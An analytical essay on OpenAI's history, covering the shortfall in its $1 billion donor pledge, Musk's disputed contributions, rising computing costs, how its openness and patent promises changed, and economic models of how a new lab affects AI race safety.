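| YC Research | Nothing |

Hoffman's foundation gave $1 million through YC and then $5 million "in 2017 and 2018". TechCrunch does not make clear whether that was one gift or two, but its total for all donors adds up only if the foundation gave $5 million in each year.

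Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million and then forgave both the loan and the interest. OpenAI's application for tax exemption had mentioned a $10 million loan from him, so it may have drawn only part of the money. The recorded gift is about an eighth of the $30 million he was supposed to give over three years, although he could have given more anonymously.

Brockman pledged $100,000 in a 2015 email to help attract other donors in Silicon Valley, but he told the jury, "I did not end up donating, that's true," according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*. Whether Thiel donated is less clear. OpenAI received $100,000 in 2018 from a donor-advised fund popular with conservatives and libertarians, but nothing ties that money to him. Even if it was his, it would be 0.01% of the $1 billion pledged.

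Two of the nine funders, Musk and Altman, seem to have provided all the contributions that OpenAI reported for 2016, its first full year. The total was $13,784,637, exactly the sum of two items that TechCrunch found separately: $10 million from YC Org, the charity that held gifts for OpenAI before it had its own tax exemption, and Altman's forgiven loan of $3,784,637. The Musk Foundation had given YC Org $10 million that year.

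Some of the largest later donors were not among the nine. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in three equal instalments from 2017 to 2019, through a nonprofit controlled by Dustin Moskovitz. Altman had once wanted Moskovitz to help govern the laboratory. Another $30 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs donor-advised funds, so the original donor is unknown. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, in an account of Altman's testimony, also lists two other donors, Valve co-founder Gabe Newell and Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research.

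These gifts make the pledge look worse, because the launch statement attributed the whole billion to "these funders". Excluding Open Philanthropy's grant, OpenAI received about $103 million, or 10% of what the nine funders had supposedly committed. If the money from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation also came from someone outside the nine, they gave at most 7%.

### How much Musk gave

Musk has described his own share in several ways. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had donated "~$100M", as Fortune (2023) reported, and two months later he told CNBC that the sum was around $50 million. The main figures are these:

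| Figure | Who gave it | When |
|---|---|---|
| $31.4 million | Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money | August 2017 |
| About $100 million | Musk, on Twitter | March 2023 |
| About $50 million | Musk, on CNBC | May 2023 |
| At most $57.4 million | TechCrunch | May 2023 |
| Less than $45 million | OpenAI | March 2024 |
| About $44 million | Musk's lawsuit | 2024 |
| $38 million | Musk, under oath | April 2026 |

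The claim that Musk gave $100 million was certainly wrong. TechCrunch found $75.8 million from other donors, which left at most $57.4 million of the total for Musk. Even that figure was too high, because it counted any gift a donor would not disclose as zero.

The $44 million figure covers 2016 to 2020 and comes from Musk's complaint, as The Decoder reported, not from a court finding. An amended complaint, quoted by The Hans India, lists over $15 million for 2016 and nearly $20 million for 2017.

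The remaining difference, between $44 million and $38 million, probably depends on what each figure includes. Musk told the jury that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms", so the higher figure may also include donated property. He gave OpenAI four Tesla cars for its employees, for example, but they were worth only about $250,000 and would explain little of the difference.

The figures may instead cover different periods. PBS dated the $38 million to December 2015 through May 2017, which would leave out more than three years of later payments. But by August 2017, Birchall had counted only $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017, so the $38 million probably includes some later rent. Musk's charitable fund paid $175,000 a month in rent in 2017. Three more years at that rate would add $6.3 million to Birchall's total, bringing it to $37.7 million.

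In October 2022, Musk complained to Altman that he had "provided almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding", using start-up terms for the first rounds of investment. He was exaggerating, but not absurdly, since Birchall's total equals about two-thirds of the contributions OpenAI reported for 2016 and 2017. Over the whole period to 2021, Musk provided between 29% and 33% of contributions, depending on whether one uses his testimony or his legal complaint.

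### Intermediaries, rent and donated computing

Musk gave through YC Org and donor-advised funds, and he lost track of the money. In July 2016, Birchall told him that the first quarterly contribution had not gone out on time because OpenAI had no legal entity ready to receive it. "So I haven't sent anything to OpenAI?" Musk wrote. "That's a really big deal. My credibility is at stake here." Birchall reassured him that the money had since gone through another charity.

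This is how OpenAI could argue in court that Musk "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI". That may be right about who legally owned the money when OpenAI received it, but it is misleading about who paid. Routing money through YC Org also affected the yearly figures. In 2016, YC Org received $15 million from a single contributor, almost certainly Musk, but passed on only $10 million to OpenAI.

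Musk also paid the rent on OpenAI's main office, the Pioneer Building in San Francisco. He testified that it was $3 million a year, according to The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*, though payments of $175,000 a month come to $2.1 million a year. He refused to put Altman's name on the lease, because he was "personally on the hook", and he wanted to use some of the space for Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says he stopped paying the rent in 2020.

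Form 990 counts only some of this help as contributions. It includes a cash grant for rent, but not the free use of a building or donated services such as computing time. The public version also normally omits donors' names. OpenAI therefore received somewhat more than $133.2 million in help, and its public returns alone don't show exactly who provided it.

Donated computing could have made the biggest difference. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk a draft agreement under which Microsoft would charge OpenAI $10 million for three years of computing with a list price of $60 million. OpenAI would have to try out Microsoft's AI software and "evangelize" it to other developers. Musk replied that the offer "made me feel nauseous", and Altman said Microsoft had already agreed to drop that requirement. Four days later, Musk's aide Sam Teller reported a new offer, "for a full $50m", with no promotional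 duties and either side free to leave at any time. Musk accepted, provided Microsoft did not use the deal in its marketing.

At list prices, the discount in the first offer was worth $50 million, more than all the cash Musk gave. Its real value was lower, because large customers seldom pay list prices. Either side could also leave the deal. Musk had wanted "No contract", but Altman said the team wanted more certainty that the computers would be available, which was reasonable for a laboratory planning three years of experiments.

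### Why most of the money never came

In 2016, OpenAI had 52 employees and received more money than it spent, so it did not need anything close to $1 billion. Donors could reasonably keep their money until the laboratory had a use for it, as the launch statement had indicated.

This cannot explain the shortfall in OpenAI's 2018 fundraising. OpenAI tried to raise $100 million that year and got slightly less than $50 million, according to The Verge's report on Altman's testimony. If the nine funders had still been willing to provide $1 billion, Altman could have asked them for some of it.

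By then Musk had stopped his quarterly donations. In August 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Birchall told Musk that he had "held off" on the usual $5 million and asked whether to continue. Musk said yes. On 20 September he told his co-founders that he would not fund OpenAI again until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was just "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman testified that OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash". Hoffman then covered salaries and operating costs, according to OpenAI.

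Musk's complaint was reasonable in itself. A donor to a charity does not have to keep paying while its leaders plan to turn the work into a business they will partly own. But he had held back the August payment while negotiating to own most of that business himself. As late as 13 September, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He probably objected mainly to paying for a company he might not control.

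The dispute explains the cash crisis much better than it explains why donations fell so far short of the $1 billion pledged. Musk had roughly kept to the agreed $20 million a year until that August. If he had continued through 2018, he would have given $60 million in total, between $16 million and $22 million more than he did. The difference was a lot of money for OpenAI, but only about 2% of the pledge.

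In a November 2015 email, Musk had offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. If he gave $38 million, everyone else gave about $95 million. Under that offer, he would have been responsible for roughly $905 million of the $1 billion.

Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt questioned Musk about his contributions in April 2026. Savitt asked, "you didn't contribute a billion dollars to OpenAI, did you?" Musk answered that by around 2017 he had become concerned about OpenAI's direction and started to lose trust in the team. When Savitt repeated the question, Musk said he had also contributed his ideas and reputation, and added, "Without me, it would not exist." The judge told him to answer, and he said he had contributed $38 million.

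Musk was right that his name had value, particularly in recruiting, but he had promised to make up a shortfall in money, which his reputation could not do. His loss of trust is a better defence because it explains why he stopped contributing in 2017. It does not show that the public was ever right to think OpenAI had secure commitments of $1 billion.

### The rising cost of computing

While Musk was losing interest in funding OpenAI, Sutskever was finding that it needed much more money. In June 2017 he explained to Musk why small laboratories could no longer keep up. A large computer cluster had once allowed a company to run more experiments at the same time, but not to run a single large experiment much faster. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of processors on one experiment, so they could make it 100 times bigger without it taking much longer. As a result, the smallest cluster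 a laboratory needed to compete was 10 to 100 times larger than before.

In July he estimated what this would cost. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. Buying them would cost up to $12 million, and running them would cost another $5 million to $6 million over the next year. The total was more than all the contributions OpenAI had reported for 2016. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 processors. OpenAI's spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, and he thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. If the true cost was close to that limit, the whole $1 billion pledge would have paid for about a tenth of the hardware, with nothing left for staff.

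Seventeen months earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that large clusters were less important than talented people. The new estimate was rough, but he was right that computing costs would rise. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's yearly bill for cloud computing rose from $2.3 million in 2016 to $7.9 million the next year, and then almost quadrupled to $30.6 million in 2018. The last increase accounts for nearly all of the growth in OpenAI's total spending that year, while the salaries on its tax return fell. In February 2018, OpenAI also agreed to spend at least $63 million over two years on computing from Google, the company it had been founded to counter, a sum that no single year's donations would have covered.

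OpenAI's rising costs explain why it came to need so much money, but its funders' preference for investing over donating better explains why they didn't give it. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that there was "appetite for donations" among the people he had approached and "very large appetite for investments". Hoffman's foundation, for example, gave the nonprofit about $11 million but invested $50 million in the for-profit arm, where the money might earn a return.

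Most of the billion dollars was probably just Musk's offer to cover whatever the other funders didn't give. The other eight do not seem to have promised anything close to a billion, and when Musk made his offer, the planned budget was so small that he was unlikely to have to honour it soon. By the time OpenAI needed hundreds of millions, he no longer trusted the people he would have been giving the money to.

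### What the gap did to the nonprofit

OpenAI depended heavily on one donor, even though its founders had argued that a nonprofit would be free from shareholders' demands. Musk had no shares and only one vote on the board, but he could put the payroll at risk by holding back a quarterly payment. A $1 billion endowment, which OpenAI could have invested and lived on, would have protected it from this kind of pressure for years.

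The founders disagreed about how much more they could raise as a charity. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman was confident only of tens of millions, which proved right for the following year. He also said that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who disliked the idea of a for-profit company, might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, and mentioned a figure of $100 million. Karnofsky had not firmly committed to this, and Open Philanthropy's known gifts totaled $30 million.

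OpenAI's leaders also considered an initial coin offering, which would have raised money by selling a new cryptocurrency to the public. Members of its safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk said OpenAI would lose its credibility. By the end of January 2018 they had dropped the idea. Their willingness to consider it suggests they were relying little on the $1 billion pledge that supposedly backed the charity.

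Even the full billion might not have kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for long. Its spending rose by 80% from 2017 to 2018. If the funders had paid in full and spending had kept growing at that rate, the remaining $908 million would have run out in the second half of 2022, around the time OpenAI was preparing to release ChatGPT. OpenAI would then have needed more than $500 million a year in new donations. Full payment could therefore have delayed the founders' turn to investors by about four years. Altman said in October 2019 that OpenAI would need more money than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019: *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*).

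## Judging how far the promise of openness was kept

In 2015 OpenAI made promises about papers, code, patents and collaboration. Its staff largely kept them for about three years, and many people outside OpenAI used the results.

### Software and papers, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI published Gym, its first major software release, in April 2016. Gym is a toolkit for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that the founding team wanted to work on first. Researchers had trouble comparing their results because each group used its own tasks or slightly different versions of the same task. Gym gave them a shared collection of tasks, from balancing a pole to playing Atari games, and a single way to connect a program to any of them. At each step the program chooses an action, and Gym returns what the program can now observe, a reward, and a signal if the attempt is over. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) also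 describes a website with scoreboards where users could submit their results.

By 2023, other researchers had cited the Gym paper more than 5,000 times and there were hundreds of libraries of tasks, according to *PyFlyt* (2023), a paper about simulated drones. *Gymnasium* (2024) calls Gym the "de facto standard" in its field. Volunteers eventually took over maintenance with their own version, also called Gymnasium. They didn't need OpenAI's help because Gym's licence let anyone change the code.

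Universe, which OpenAI released in December 2016, was more ambitious and less successful. It let a program use ordinary games and websites as a person would, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI gave it up in 2018 and directed users to another tool.

In 2017 OpenAI began publishing Baselines, a set of carefully tested versions of existing reinforcement-learning algorithms. A small bug can make such an algorithm learn badly without stopping it, so a researcher may blame the method instead of the code. Baselines gave researchers reliable code to compare their own work with. Outside programmers later built an improved version, Stable Baselines.

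The most influential method in Baselines was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which John Schulman and his colleagues published in July 2017. A program that changes its behaviour too much after a few lucky attempts can lose what it has already learned, so PPO limits each change. Let *r* be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let *A* measure how much better than expected the action turned out. With a typical setting, the program adjusts itself to maximise the average of

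min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*)

where "clip" replaces any value of *r* outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. Suppose the program used to choose a good action 10% of the time. It gains by raising that to 12%, but it gains nothing from going further until it has collected new experience.

DeepMind published research using PPO about two weeks before OpenAI's own paper on the method came out. It could do so because Schulman and Pieter Abbeel had already described PPO in a conference tutorial, teaching it to competitors a year after DeepMind had tried to lure OpenAI's recruits away. In DeepMind's paper, *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to run, jump and crouch past obstacles, mainly by rewarding them for moving forward. They used a version of PPO that ran on many computers at once. It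 performed about as well as an older method of Schulman's and took much less time, according to *A Concise Introduction to Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (2022).

OpenAI later used PPO to train ChatGPT, and DeepSeek adapted the algorithm to train R1, the open model that embarrassed American laboratories in January 2025. OpenAI therefore helped its rivals by publishing, as Andrej Karpathy had warned Musk it might.

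In these years OpenAI also kept its promise to collaborate. In 2016 its researchers wrote a widely read paper on practical safety problems with colleagues from Google Brain, Stanford and Berkeley. A year later they worked with DeepMind on teaching a program what people want. A person watched two short clips of the program's behaviour and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the program's reward. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT.

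### How OpenAI's practice changed

OpenAI announced the change in advance. In its Charter of April 2018, a statement of principles that was still on its website in June 2026, the company said it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This was a fair warning and much easier to find than the founders' private reservations of 2016. The main objection is that OpenAI did not define what counted as a safety concern or let anyone else judge, so outsiders could not tell whether it was withholding research for safety or for profit.

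OpenAI first acted on the warning in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion weights that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI published a paper and a version less than a tenth of that size, but feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. Many researchers thought that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, perhaps for publicity, and they could not check its claims without the model. Withholding it also gave limited protection, because that August two computer scientists from Brown University built and released their own version using about $50,000 worth of computing.

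OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the original worry "misplaced", though he credited it with leading OpenAI to release its systems gradually and learn from each step. GPT-2 best fits the temporary secrecy that Brockman outlined for Wired in 2016, because OpenAI gave a safety reason for withholding the model and released it nine months later.

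In 2020, OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3's design, size and sources of training data in a long paper, but the company never released the weights and sold access to the model instead. It explained that the income would pay for research, that few people could run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused the service. The last reason was about safety, but the first was commercial and hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier promise not to keep information private "for private benefit". Reconciling the two became even harder in September 2020, when OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

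OpenAI stopped describing how it built its best models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The technical report was almost a hundred pages long and included test scores and a long discussion of risks, but it omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such large models. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI objected that people need to know what data went into a model to judge its biases and decide where not to use it.

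Sutskever told The Verge that competition was, for the time being, a more important reason than safety for OpenAI to share less, but that safety would matter more later. He also said of OpenAI's earlier approach, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," arguing that it made no sense to open-source an AI that would eventually be extremely powerful. In 2016 he had already expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to AGI, so his view had changed less than this suggests. The competitive reason was new, and it is much harder to defend, because the founders had created a nonprofit partly so that its research would not depend on competitive concerns.

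Sutskever has continued to act on this view since leaving OpenAI. According to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*, his laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, had published no research by the summer of 2026, two years after he founded it.

### The mission in the tax returns

OpenAI's tax returns also included a promise about openness. Each year, a nonprofit must briefly describe its mission or most significant activities on Form 990. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024.

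| Year covered | What OpenAI wrote about its mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Help the world build safe AI and spread the benefits; "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" |
| 2018 and 2019 | The same, without the sentence about a larger community and open sharing |
| 2020 | "Benefit humanity" instead of "benefit humanity as a whole" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI itself, and "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
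| 2022 and 2023 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, lists the same six versions, which amount to five changes, not six. The word "safely" also appears only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, not in every return before 2024, although all the earlier versions mention safe AI.

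The promise to share "plans and capabilities" went beyond the launch statement in one way, because it covered what OpenAI intended to build next, which outsiders may not learn from published papers. However, OpenAI wrote only that it "want[ed] to" do this, and the sentence appeared in just two tax returns before OpenAI dropped it from the return for 2018. Charities file their returns after the year ends, so OpenAI made the deletion in 2019 or later. By then it had probably withheld GPT-2 and set up its for-profit arm.

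Willison writes that the mission statement has "actual legal weight" because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its exemption. He is a programmer rather than a tax lawyer, but this seems broadly right. An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury, and a regulator or a court could use it as evidence of the charity's stated purpose. But a nonprofit's governing document is its certificate of incorporation, not its tax return. OpenAI's duty under the 2015 certificate to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable" ended when it rewrote the certificate in April 2020, not when it deleted the sentence about sharing from its mission statement.

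The same is true of the short 2024 version, which looks like the most drastic change in the series. It closely follows the purpose in OpenAI's certificate from four years earlier. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University wrote that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it. He may well be right, but the problem began before the 2024 return.

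### Open models since GPT-2

In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing another open language model, about as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers (reproduced from the trial exhibits in Willison, 2026). He wanted to do it before the British company Stability AI or someone else did, because it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Altman was proposing openness partly to keep competitors out, although the founders had presented it as a way to keep power from concentrating in one company.

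OpenAI did not release such a model for almost three years. Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023, and Chinese companies followed with increasingly good ones. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing weights. Willison quotes him as answering that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy. Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority. Less than two years earlier, Sutskever, another of the founders, had said that OpenAI was wrong to have shared so much.

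In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a language model in two sizes, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. Altman said he wanted to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible". Fortune (2025) called it OpenAI's first open model since GPT-2, which is true only of language models. OpenAI had released the weights of CLIP, which matches images with text, in 2021 and those of Whisper, which transcribes speech, in 2022. People used gpt-oss heavily, and in April 2026 OpenAI's Hugging Face page showed 4.34 million recent downloads of the larger model and 7.35 million of the smaller.

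OpenAI withheld the training data and other material needed to rebuild gpt-oss. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a model open source only if its developer publishes the data and code along with the weights. Few companies meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. OpenAI is more unusual in how little of what it has built it has released. It launched GPT-5, a stronger model, two days after gpt-oss and kept the weights private.

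OpenAI's later open models have been for narrow tasks. In October 2025 it released two versions of gpt-oss that check whether content breaks a set of rules, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). It developed them with ROOST, an organisation that makes online safety tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. In 2026 it released a model that removes personal details from text, according to LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026). Lambert's timeline of 18 important open-weight releases from February 2023 to August 2026 includes only one by OpenAI, gpt-oss.

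OpenAI still publishes a lot of other research. Its Hugging Face page lists 13 datasets, including tests of mathematics, medical advice and office work, which other developers can use to measure their own models. It has also published mathematical proofs that its models found in 2026. Mathematicians can check these proofs and build on them, which benefits the public, but they cannot learn from a proof how OpenAI made a model capable of finding it. Papers describing a laboratory's best methods, like those on PPO and GPT-3, would be more useful to other AI researchers. In early November 2026, the five latest entries on OpenAI's list of releases all announced commercial products.

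OpenAI's political position on open models is unclear. In July 2026 it was warning American policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Later that month it signed the industry letter in favour of such models, within a day of its publication. Its spokesperson told Axios that open source was part of "democratizing access" but belonged within a national framework, which OpenAI had not described in detail. These positions are compatible if OpenAI wants rules only for the most capable open models. But it also sells closed models, so it would gain from rules that made open ones harder to release. Fast Company Middle East is sceptical of the whole industry's enthusiasm, arguing that investors in closed laboratories will not get the returns they want if the best models are free.

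### Patents and the pledge of 2024

OpenAI had a reputation for protecting its inventions through secrecy instead of patents. That reputation was out of date by 2024, when eleven of its patents and patent applications became public, according to The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024). OpenAI was also asking patent offices to grant its applications unusually quickly. A company that only wants to stop others from patenting its idea can publish it, so OpenAI evidently wanted the legal rights as well, perhaps to defend itself.

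OpenAI promises in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to use its patents "only defensively". The page is dated February 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates the pledge to 11 October 2024. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI might be preparing for suits by competitors and firms that make money from asserting patents.

The pledge protects people only if they do not threaten or sue OpenAI, help anyone else to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), by the patent law firm MBHB, criticises these exceptions as very broad. The last one is the most worrying, because OpenAI did not define harm. OpenAI may have meant fraud or hacking, but a competitor that takes its customers also harms it in the ordinary sense of the word.

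It is also unclear whether anyone could enforce the patent pledge. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse, doubted that it had definite legal backing and noted that OpenAI could still sue under copyright, trade-secret or contract law (Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*). Courts have rarely dealt with such pledges. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, a legal article, relies on a British dispute between the vaccine makers Moderna and Pfizer, in which a court analysed such a pledge for the first time.

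### A verdict on each promise

The first four promises in the table come from the launch statement. The others are statements that OpenAI or Altman made elsewhere between 2015 and 2017.

| Promise | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage researchers to publish papers and blog posts | Kept for a time | OpenAI still publishes, but since GPT-4 it has withheld how it builds its best models |
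| Encourage researchers to publish code | Kept for a time | It shared its main research tools until 2018, and now shares selected tools and models |
| Share all patents with the world | Dropped | It replaced sharing with a conditional promise not to sue |
| Collaborate freely with other institutions | Kept for a time | It still has partners, but they cannot freely work on its leading models |
| Make everything it develops available to everyone (Altman, 2015) | Dropped | It has never released the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4 |
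| Openly share plans and capabilities (tax returns) | Dropped | It deleted the sentence from the return for 2018 |
| Keep nothing private for private benefit (website) | Dropped | It cited competition as a reason for secrecy in 2023 |

The verdict on papers is the most debatable, because OpenAI promised only to "strongly encourage" researchers to publish, and they have never stopped publishing. The promise was also vague enough to allow exceptions for particular results, such as GPT-2. But by 2023 the exception covered OpenAI's main work, and a laboratory does not strongly encourage researchers to publish if it forbids them to describe their most important work.

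OpenAI has less excuse for dropping its promise to share patents than for dropping its other promises. Releasing a powerful model might help criminals, and publishing a training method might help competitors, but sharing a patent gives away no secrets. OpenAI could offer everyone a free licence and still reserve the right to withdraw it from anyone who sued the company.

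## Working out how one more lab could speed up a race

OpenAI's papers and software saved other developers a lot of work. For people who fear AGI, as Musk did, that help is one way founding OpenAI could have done harm. A new laboratory might bring AGI closer, leaving everyone less time to prepare, and it might also make developers less careful. Either harm can happen without the other. Free software can speed up research at a company that tests its systems as thoroughly as before, and two rivals can both cut their testing without learning anything new.

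### Four ways a newcomer can matter

A new lab most directly affects companies already in the field. A manager who thinks nobody is close behind can delay a product for more tests, but once a serious rival appears, the company might lose its lead by waiting. If OpenAI had this effect on Google, Google's plans should have changed soon after OpenAI did something impressive, and very little before that, because few companies hurry to beat a rival they expect to fail. OpenAI did not speed Google up if Google kept to its old schedule or changed it because of Facebook.

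A new laboratory also needs staff, but few people could build leading AI systems in 2015 and training more takes years. At first, then, it mostly hires researchers away from other employers. But competing offers raise pay, and high pay attracts students, engineers from other fields and investors. Pay should therefore rise first, at the laboratories it recruits from, and the number of researchers should grow some years later. Companies were already paying AI researchers a lot before OpenAI existed, so the test is whether pay rose faster after its founding than the earlier trend would suggest.

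Publishing a method saves other developers time, and how much depends on how soon someone else would have discovered it. A method that three groups are about to find may speed up the field by a few weeks, and a surprising one by years. If publication speeds up rivals, they should use the work soon after it appears, and the effect should weaken once the laboratory keeps its best methods secret. The effect may not disappear, because competitors can learn from a successful product which approach is worth copying, even if they have to work out the details.

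Employees may also leave to start their own laboratories, taking what they have learned with them. If every laboratory produced another one every five years, a single founding would lead to four laboratories after ten years. This effect should appear late, and the later companies should be founded by former colleagues who had worked on the first laboratory's main systems. Simply counting these companies would exaggerate the effect, since someone who left OpenAI to start a company might otherwise have left Google to do it.

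A laboratory that published nothing would not help its rivals through its papers, but it would still alarm them, bid for their researchers and train future founders of other laboratories.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Altman's reasoning in 2015 depended partly on how much safety a new competitor would cost. Two years earlier, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, had tried to calculate this. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the risk depends on these quantities:

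- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team does not care who succeeds. At 1, it thinks another team's success would be as bad as a disaster.
- µ is the importance of capability. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

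The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

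In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *s* × *e* × ε/µ. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

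*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the result is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams that are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and µ = 2, *s* is 1 and there is no risk. Adding a third team lowers every team's safety to 2/3, which creates a one-in-three chance of disaster even though the new team is no more reckless than the others.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. If every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it gives up just enough safety to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. Its average lead shrinks as more teams join, so it gives up more safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ = 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

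| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 3 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 3 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own | 19% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 32% | 42% | 53% |

In this example, three teams that mildly dislike each other are never more dangerous than two bitter enemies, and are usually safer. A newcomer could therefore reduce the risk if it made the field friendlier. If it made the field more hostile, it would raise the risk both by adding a team and by increasing the enmity. When teams know only their own capability, adding a third team and doubling the enmity raises the risk from 19% to 50%.

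An extra team does not always raise the risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk stays at zero as long as µ is at least *e* × *n*, where *n* includes the new team. When teams know only their own capability and µ is large, an extra team can lower the risk. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, a third team lowers it from 3% to 1.6%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. When all capabilities are public, an extra team always raises the risk.

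The model covers only the temptation to hurry. It does not include time, so a newcomer cannot bring AGI forward by publishing methods or attracting money. It also assumes that all teams follow the same rule when choosing how careful to be, which rules out what OpenAI's founders were counting on, that a newcomer could care more about safety than its rivals do.

### What later research changes

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a careful pace. In their model, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while the level of technology that is safe gradually rises, and both suffer if there is a disaster. They can race forever only if the risk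 is low. The results probably differ because these firms keep making choices over time, while teams in the older model choose once and cannot reward restraint. Each firm can agree to go slowly as long as the other does, but only if it can see what the other is doing.

If this is right, OpenAI's early promise to share its plans and capabilities could have made a race safer, provided its rivals did the same. Publishing a training method differs because it also makes everyone more capable.

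*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also summarises a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) that if an industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts spending towards speed. A newcomer could therefore do harm even if all its researchers and money came from existing laboratories.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into impatience for future gains, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. A new rival most obviously intensifies the contest. A company with no rivals could still move too fast, because some of the harm from a disaster would fall on others.

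In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is weak evidence about how a company would act when lives are at stake, but the result resembles the older model, in which weak teams take the most risks. It suggests that the newcomer itself may be dangerous while it catches up. On launch day, Musk told OpenAI's staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

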